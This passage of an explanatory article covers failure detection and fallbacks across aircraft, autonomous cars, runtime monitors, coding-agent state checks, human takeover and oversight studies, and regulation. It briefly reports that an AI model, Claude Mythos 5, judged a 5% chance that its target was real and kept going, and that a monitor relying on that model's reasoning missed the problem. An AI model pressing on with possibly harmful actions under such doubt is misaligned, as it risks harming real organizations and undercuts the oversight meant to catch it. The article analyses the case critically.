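Aircraft maintenance uses similar tests. Before each grounded MAX could return to service, its operator had to hold each angle sensor at a known position with a fixture and check the reading. According to the FAA, the installation procedures in place before the crash would have revealed the Lion Air sensor's miscalibration, but investigators couldn't establish that anyone had performed the test properly.

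The revised MAX software also checks, when it powers up and after every landing, that the switches for blocking a faulty trim command still work. Because these switches do nothing on a normal flight, a broken one could otherwise go unnoticed until it was needed.

### Checking outputs against a rule

Runtime verification checks a system's behavior against a formal rule while the system runs. *Taming Silent Failures* (Yang and Wang, 2025) uses a framework called FAME to build a runtime monitor for a camera model that detects pedestrians. Once the model classifies an object within 30 meters ahead as a pedestrian, the rule requires it to detect that object with confidence above 0.8 in at least 90% of frames while the object stays in that range.

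The monitor uses a rule that pedestrians don't suddenly vanish. In one simulated drive, sun glare made the model miss a nearby pedestrian for 12 frames in a row. The monitor raised an alarm because the pedestrian had disappeared from the model's detections without leaving the area.

Yang and Wang tested the monitor in a driving simulator, with 100 normal scenarios and 100 that added rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians. The camera model failed in 31 of the difficult scenarios, and the monitor caught 29 of these failures, or 93.5%. It raised no false alarms in the normal scenarios, which is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to 3.6%. It used less than 0.1% as much processing time as the camera model.

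The 93.5% detection rate is based on only 31 failures, so the true rate could be as low as about 79%. The test also covered only one camera model and one rule. The researchers judged the model's failures by the same safety requirement that the monitor was built to check, so the result is little evidence of how well the monitor detects other kinds of failure. The false alarm result doesn't cover the difficult scenarios, where fog or glare might trigger needless alarms.

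In both missed failures, the camera model confidently classified a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue. The rule applied only to objects classified as pedestrians, so the model's output didn't break it. Yang and Wang propose another rule that a real pedestrian must never be classified as a statue. A simulator records which objects are really pedestrians, but a car on the road would need another source of evidence to apply that rule.

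### Re-reading the real state

A software agent can often check its beliefs directly by querying files and databases. It can test its assumptions before it acts and check afterwards whether the action worked.

*StateMirror* (Shan, Huo and colleagues, 2026) presents a check of the first kind for coding agents. Before a command runs, ordinary software extracts the command's assumptions, such as that a file exists or that a module contains a certain function, and checks them against the live environment. On 2,508 actions, 94% of its warnings were correct, and it caught about 72% of the false assumptions, as inferred from the published scores. It typically took 1.5 milliseconds and used no tokens, while the most accurate language-model judge took almost 18 seconds and performed worse.

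In live runs of 79 tasks where agents had made such mistakes, the check reduced running time by 15.8% and token use by 11.8% but didn't increase the number of tasks solved. This is probably because most of these mistakes would have produced an error message anyway, so the warning mainly saved the agent a failed attempt. Shan and colleagues exclude commands that run successfully but do the wrong thing. The checker also lets a command through when it can't tell whether an assumption is true.

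Checks after an action matter most when the agent can't tell whether the action happened. Suppose an agent sends a payment request and the connection times out. The bank may have made the payment even though the confirmation got lost, so trying again could pay twice. Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, tested software that checks the real state before retrying and retries only if the action hasn't taken effect. It also labels each request so the receiving system can recognize a repeat.

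They ran 300 simulated episodes of two office tasks with one language model. These were the results at the highest fault level:

| Task | Measure | Retrying without a check | Checking first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activating a customer's account | Runs with a duplicated action | 72% | 20% |
| Activating a customer's account | Task success | 64% | 100% |
| Recording an invoice | Runs with a duplicated action | 76% | 20% |
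| Recording an invoice | Task success | 96% | 100% |

The comparison somewhat overstates the method's advantage, because the researchers told the other agent to retry without checking and not to use the labels. The success score also seems not to have penalized some duplicates. The account task called for exactly one welcome message, but the agent that checked first was scored as successful in every run even though it duplicated an action in a fifth of them. Most of the benefit seems to come from the check, since in a separate test, checking without retrying succeeded about 80% of the time, compared with 72% for checking and then retrying and 58% for retrying without a check.

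The check has to read current data and test the right details. Many databases take a moment to show an update everywhere, so an immediate check may read an old copy and trigger the duplicate action it was meant to prevent. Mansoor and colleagues therefore let the check return "unknown", in which case the software waits and checks again. Checking only that an invoice exists would also miss a wrong amount, so someone has to define success for each kind of action. That is probably the largest drawback of this approach.

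*ToolGate* (2026) checks tool calls before and after they run. Of the calls it rejected, 6.3% were rejected because the reply reported success but contained nothing useful, and 1.8% because the state update didn't match what should have happened. These percentages don't show how common such failures are among all calls.

### Where to measure on a limited budget

An agent that can make only a few checks may choose the wrong ones. *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked* (2026) gave agents notes from earlier work and let them verify only two. It builds on earlier evidence that agents mostly check notes that support their existing plan and neglect notes that state a constraint, even though the constraint may be out of date. Reassigning one of the two checks to a record the decision depended on prevented some of the resulting bad decisions.

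Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AgentSoV*, offer a mathematical way to choose measurement points in systems made up of several language-model agents. From healthy runs, their software learns to predict the output of each stage from earlier stages. After a failed run, it compares the residuals with the pattern that an error at each stage would produce. To choose which outputs to monitor, it finds the set that maximizes

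log det(Σ Iₖ + ηE)

The matrix Iₖ measures how much output k reveals about each possible fault relative to normal variation, E is the identity matrix, and η is a small constant that keeps the calculation stable. The determinant, det, is large when the chosen outputs reveal the faults clearly and make them easy to tell apart.

For example, suppose a search agent finds facts, a coding agent analyzes them and a third agent writes the final answer. A search error shifts all three outputs by twice their normal variation. An analysis error shifts only the last two, by the same amount. The owner can monitor two outputs, and leaving out the small constant gives:

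| Outputs monitored | Total signal | Determinant |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis and final answer | 16 | (8 × 8) − (8 × 8) = 0 |
| Search and analysis | 12 | (8 × 4) − (4 × 4) = 16 |

The total signal is the sum of the squared shifts from both faults. The first pair has the stronger signal, but its two outputs shift in the same way whichever fault occurs, so they can't be used to tell which agent made the mistake. The second pair can be used for this because only a search error shifts the search output.

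In tests on Magentic-One, monitoring 10% of the stages located errors as well as monitoring all of them. A set of simpler tool-use tasks needed much wider coverage. Even with every stage monitored, the method found the exact faulty step in only 39% of failed Magentic-One runs, compared with 14% for random guessing. The tests used runs already known to have failed, so they don't show how well monitoring a few stages would detect a failure as it happens.

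More measurements sometimes made the results worse. In another set of runs, ignoring the outputs of either of two agents improved accuracy, apparently because those outputs obscured signs of the fault. Zhang, Xu and colleagues found that the value of an agent's output depended on the agent's role and position in the system.

A second monitor is also redundant if it relies on the same misleading source as the first. *Verify by Doing* (2026) describes an agent's budget workbook where recalculating the sums and net figures from the workbook's own cells could show only that the arithmetic was consistent. Checking whether it assigned each expense to the right payer required the original records. Anthropic's monitor had the same weakness when it relied on Mythos 5's reasoning and treated everything as simulated.

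A second monitor can still catch the first one's processing mistakes. The revised 737 MAX has two flight control computers that check each other's trim commands. The standby computer switches to the same data as the operating one, so a disagreement points to a computing fault. If the shared angle reading is wrong, both computers can calculate the same wrong command, and detecting the error then depends on the separate comparison between the plane's two angle sensors.

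## What should a system do when it cannot tell whether it is wrong?

Even with extra sensors and checks, a system often has to act while unsure whether something is wrong. It can carry on or switch to a fallback, a safer behavior such as stopping or asking a person. Either choice can be a mistake, so the better one depends on how likely an error is and how much harm each mistake would do.

### When to intervene

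Let p be the probability that something is wrong, C the cost of a needless intervention, and M the cost of a missed error, meaning the extra loss compared with catching it. Intervening is a mistake with probability 1 − p and carrying on is a mistake with probability p, so their expected costs are (1 − p)C and pM. Intervening is cheaper when

p > C ÷ (C + M)

Suppose the food in the cold store is worth $5,000 and calling someone out at night costs $100. If the door is open, a visit costs $100 and saves the food, while staying away loses $5,000, so a missed error costs $4,900 more than a caught one. The threshold for sending someone is 100 ÷ (100 + 4,900), or 2%. At a 3% chance of an open door, the owner should send someone, even though 97 of every 100 such visits would be needless.

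Claude Mythos 5 once estimated a 5% chance that its target was real and kept going. If harming a real organization is 1,000 times as bad as needlessly pausing an exercise, pausing is the better choice whenever that chance is above about 0.1%, so even its low estimate was a strong reason to stop.

The rule assumes that the fallback works. If half of the night visits come too late to save the food, the threshold doubles to 4%. The rule also requires a trustworthy probability, which an overconfident model can't provide. And it leaves out the option of waiting, which may be better than either of the other two if another reading will arrive in a minute and the delay does little harm.

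### Why most alarms about rare failures are false

Suppose one run in 1,000 fails, and a monitor detects 95% of failures but also raises a false alarm in 5% of healthy runs. In 100,000 runs, the expected results are:

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Failed runs | 95 | 5 |
| Healthy runs | 4,995 | 94,905 |

Only 95 of the 5,090 alarms, about 1.9%, are real. An alarm is still informative, because it raises the probability of a failure from 0.1% to 1.9%. But if each run is a night in the cold store, that probability is just below the 2% threshold, so the owner would do slightly better to ignore the alarms than to send someone after every one.

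Even if the monitor detected every failure, the share of its alarms that were real would still be just under 2%. Cutting false alarms to 0.5% of healthy runs would instead raise that share to 16%. The original monitor would look excellent in a test where half the runs failed, because 95% of its alarms would be real. The robot failure detectors' tests included many failed attempts, so a smaller share of their alarms would be real on a robot that rarely fails.

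An operator who checks 51 alarms and finds 50 of them false has good reason to respond more slowly to the next one. But when automation rarely fails, people stop watching it closely. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites an experiment in which people detected more failures when the automation was less reliable, but still fewer than when they did the task manually.

### Cheap responses first

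A weak alarm may not justify an expensive response, but it can justify a cheap one. Suppose the owner can look through a camera at the far end of the cold store for $2. The camera check also detects 95% of open doors and gives a false alarm 5% of the time, and its mistakes are independent of the first monitor's. These are the expected costs over 1,000 nights, in which the door is left open once on average:

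| Response to an alarm | Visits | Cost of checks and visits | Cost of lost food | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore it | 0 | $0 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Send someone | 51 | $5,090 | $250 | $5,340 |
| Check the camera, then send someone if it confirms the problem | 3.4 | $442 | $488 | $930 |

A system that checks first misses more open doors, about 10% instead of 5%, but it avoids so many needless visits that the total cost falls by more than 80%. When both alarms go off, the probability that the door is open is about 27%. Reading the same thermometer twice would not achieve this, because both readings could share an error.

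A moving machine can also slow down while it gathers more information. With the reaction time and hard braking assumed earlier, a car needs about 345 feet to stop from 65 mph but only about 165 feet from 40 mph. Slowing down on a freeway is risky, though, because the car behind may not expect it. After slowing down, the system must still decide what to do next, and the Waymo car on the flooded road made the wrong decision.

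### Fallbacks that don't involve a person

A predictive model can abstain by withholding its answer and leaving the case to someone else. Suppose a model gets 100 of 1,000 cases wrong and withholds the 200 answers it is least confident about. If these include 60 of the errors, the error rate among the other 800 is 5% instead of 10%. But if its confidence is unrelated to its errors, the 200 will include only about 20 of them, and the error rate will stay at 10%. Someone also has to handle the withheld cases, because a default response, such as rejecting every loan applicant the model is unsure about, is still a decision.

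Stopping is the usual last resort for machines that move, but it is safe only if the place and the manner of stopping are safe. The Cruise car that dragged a pedestrian was trying to pull out of traffic after a collision, which was meant to be cautious. An aircraft can't stop in the air, and a robot arm that freezes while holding a pan over a flame could start a fire.

Some machines have a backup controller simple enough for engineers to prove safe under stated conditions. In this design, known as a Simplex architecture, the more complex controller stays in charge only while the backup could still keep the system safe by taking over. Suppose the cold store's backup is a plain thermostat that takes ten minutes to start the cooler at full power, and the room has to stay below 8°C. With the door open and the cooler off, the room warms by 1.6°C in that time, so the backup has to take over before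 the room reaches 6.4°C. Once running, the cooler removes 2°C every ten minutes, more than the open door adds.

That proof no longer applies if its assumptions are false. A cooler that has lost three eighths of its power removes only 1.25°C every ten minutes, so the room would keep warming. If the thermometer is stuck at 4°C, the system never switches to the backup. Engineers therefore need to check that neither the backup nor the signal that activates it depends on the parts most likely to have failed.

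Software agents can sometimes undo their actions by restoring a saved copy of their files or database. Missed errors then do less harm, so the agent can tolerate more doubt before it interrupts its work. But restoring a copy can't undo the effect of an email that someone has already read. The copy also has to be older than the error, and in Zhao and colleagues' failed coding runs, the error typically came well before its first visible sign. Restoring a copy also won't fix a faulty plan, which was the problem in many of the failed multi-agent runs.

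### How long drivers need to take over

Handing control to a person works only if that person has enough time to respond. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026) reviews 100 articles on cars that drive themselves but can ask the driver to take over. It cites an analysis of 520 takeover cases in which drivers took an average of 2.72 seconds to respond. The averages in individual studies ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Takeover times tend to have a long tail of slow responses, so a warning timed for the average driver leaves many others too little time.

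These times run only until the driver first deliberately steers or brakes. In *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk*, drivers took an average of 3.12 seconds to react and another 3.89 seconds to regain control of the car. Regaining control took up to 21.2 seconds. The averages total about seven seconds, the entire warning time that many studies give distracted drivers.

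The studies in Liang and colleagues' review recommend warning times of 5 to 15 seconds. If the warning is longer, a driver who sees no danger yet may take it for a false alarm and ignore it. But in road tests described in *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios*, two cars requested a takeover only about half a second before they left their lane. Tesla's late visibility alerts are a similar problem.

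### When the car gives no warning

A car that doesn't detect its own failure can't warn the driver, so the driver has to notice. *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* (Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues, 2020) tested how drivers respond when simulated automated steering drifts off course on a bend. Drivers took longer to react when the drift was slower, and mental workload also affected their response. A statistical model based on the results predicts high rates of unsafe outcomes in plausible failures. Real drivers may do worse, because every 15-second trial contained some drift and the participants had been told to watch for it.

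In *Driver Adaptation to Partially Automated Driving in Urban Environments*, Nkusi, Schneider and colleagues (2026) made the failure much less expected. In their first study, 22 people each completed five 25-minute simulated drives on separate days. The system always worked until about 19 minutes into the last drive, when the car approached a construction barrier without slowing while the display still showed the system as active. A 10 km/h speed limit sign stood 50 meters before the barrier. Nineteen drivers (86%) intervened only after passing the sign, when they had less than six seconds left at 30 km/h. Eight came within 1.5 seconds of a collision, and two drivers hit the barrier.

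The simulated car had a modern system for monitoring the driver's eyes. It gave increasingly urgent warnings if the driver looked away from the road for more than five seconds at a time, or for ten seconds in total within a 30-second window. A driver can avoid these warnings by looking at the road and still not realize that the car is about to fail.

The 86% figure probably exaggerates the danger, since some drivers may have noticed the barrier and waited to see whether the car would brake. That explanation fits the near misses and collisions less well. In a second study, another 23 people used a system that regularly reached known limits and asked them to take over. They trusted it less, and Nkusi and colleagues conclude that this kind of experience helps people keep monitoring and intervene better. Occasional requests for help may therefore be useful practice, as long as they aren't false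 alarms.

### Reviewing an agent's work

A person reviewing a software agent usually has more than a few seconds, but may still miss the error. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) argues that reviewing only an agent's outputs is unreliable and that people need to supervise agents while the agents are working.

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 people six short programming tasks each and a coding agent to write the code. In two of the tasks, the code passed the provided checks despite a hidden defect. Participants knew the checks covered only basic functions, but they fixed 28 of 71 hidden defects (39%). In 34 of the 43 tasks where the defect remained, they rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5.

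Participants went beyond the required checks in 65 of the 71 tasks, but their targeted checks produced evidence that could reveal the defect in only 35. In one task, the code ignored refunds when it calculated a customer's balance. Rerunning the supplied example would not necessarily show this, but testing a charge followed by an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. In five of the 35 tasks, participants produced such evidence but didn't recognize what it meant.

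Seeing the agent fail may make people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the previous task had contained a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second result is weak evidence because it comes from six people. Participants also improved from 28% in the first three tasks to 51% in the last three, after seeing how their earlier solutions had performed, though practice could explain some of that gain.

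*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) notes that studies of oversight mostly use artificial tasks or are largely conceptual. Developers who know their own software might find more defects than these participants did. They might also find fewer, because they may have many more changes to approve and hidden defects are probably rarer in their work than in this study, where one task in three had one.

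### When a whole fleet asks for help

On December 20, 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many of its traffic lights. Waymo's driverless cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request for confirmation before proceeding. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But so many cars sent requests at once that a backlog formed, and some of the delayed responses added to the congestion. Videos described in *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) showed cars stopped in the middle of the street with hazard lights flashing.

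Such a backlog can grow quickly. Suppose ten remote workers each need 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they answer 20 a minute. They can keep up with 15 requests a minute, but at 30 a minute the backlog grows by ten cars a minute and reaches 200 after 20 minutes. The next car to send a request will then wait ten minutes for a worker.

Asking for help is therefore a much larger burden when hundreds of cars do it than when one does. This raises C, the burden of asking in the intervention rule, so each car should need stronger doubts before it asks. A car can't adjust its ordinary threshold for this unless it receives information about the rest of the fleet. Waiting cars can also make the streets harder to clear. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society pointed out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so particular cars might have to be moved first.

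Waymo paused its service, told cars to pull over and brought them back to depots in waves. It then began giving its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. This should reduce needless requests for help, but it could also make a car less likely to request help when it needs it.

Waymo's account omits the number of requests, the length of the waits and the number of cars that got stuck. Without those figures, the 7,000 successful crossings don't show how well the fleet performed. The company mainly blames the power cut for the gridlock, which is plausible, but its account can't establish how much its cars contributed.

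An earthquake could cut off mobile networks as well as power, leaving robotaxis unable to reach their remote staff. Philip Koopman, an autonomous-vehicle expert at Carnegie Mellon University, told Insurance Journal (*Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, 2025) that regulators should now require proof that the cars would respond properly to an earthquake.

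### Errors that show up only across many systems

A company can detect some errors across a fleet long before any one car could. Suppose a software update doubles the rate of sudden braking from one event per 1,000 miles to two. A car that drives 100 miles a day would then brake suddenly about every five days instead of every ten. If the car's monitor is allowed one false alarm per 1,000 days, it would take about six months to detect the change, according to the delay formula for change detection. A company with 1,000 such cars would see its daily count rise from about 100 to about 200. That count normally varies by only about ten, so the company could detect the change within a day.

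Comparing a car with the rest of the fleet can reveal a dirty sensor, but not a software fault that every car shares. The company can look for faults in an update by installing it on a tenth of its cars first and comparing them with the others. To find a fault that was in the software from the start, it needs outside evidence, such as complaints, police reports or crash records.

Regulators can also use incident reports to look for patterns across companies. But a company can report only the incidents it finds, which was apparently a problem at Tesla. In 2026, NHTSA sought approval to renew its automated driving reporting requirements for three years. It wants to reduce the burden on companies and focus on safety-critical information. That could make serious crashes easier to analyze, but it could also lose reports of minor events that would have warned of a larger problem.

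### What the law requires

The EU AI Act, passed in 2024, sets duties for AI systems that it classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring or education. Article 15 requires these systems to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, and mentions backup plans as one way to achieve this. If a system keeps learning after its release, the developer must limit feedback loops in which biased outputs influence later inputs. Article 72 requires developers to collect and analyze data on a system's performance throughout its life, and Article 73 requires them to report serious incidents, generally within 15 days of learning of them.

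The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but an amendment that took effect on July 27 postponed them, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and migration now have until December 2, 2027, and systems built into products covered by certain EU safety laws have until August 2, 2028, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' summary, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The duties to monitor performance and report incidents depend on the same high-risk classification, so in practice they probably won't apply to these systems before those dates either.

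Cars mostly come under separate vehicle rules. In the EU, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* governs the approval of fully automated vehicles. It requires the driving system to recognize when it is outside its operating limits and to detect and respond to its own faults.

A UN forum approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving in June 2026, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The rules consist of two documents, neither of which automatically binds every country. The first is a UN Regulation for countries that recognize one another's vehicle approvals. The United Nations (2026) notified those countries of the draft on July 30, and it will take effect after six months, at the end of January 2027 at the earliest, unless more than a fifth of them object. The second is a Global Technical Regulation, which each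 participating country, including the United States, has to consider for its own law. A country that decides it can't adopt the rules has to explain why in writing, according to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

Both sets of rules rely less on pass-or-fail tests than on the manufacturer's safety management, its documented argument that the vehicle is safe, and monitoring after release, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). This makes sense for failures that no fixed test would cover, but it leaves regulators heavily dependent on manufacturers' evidence. A June proposal recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) would have manufacturers describe how a vehicle responds to failures, such as by using backup equipment or switching off automated functions. In October, GlobalAutoRegs reports, the European Commission proposed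 that the next phase of the rules include an emergency recovery plan for failures across a fleet, a plan that might have helped in San Francisco.
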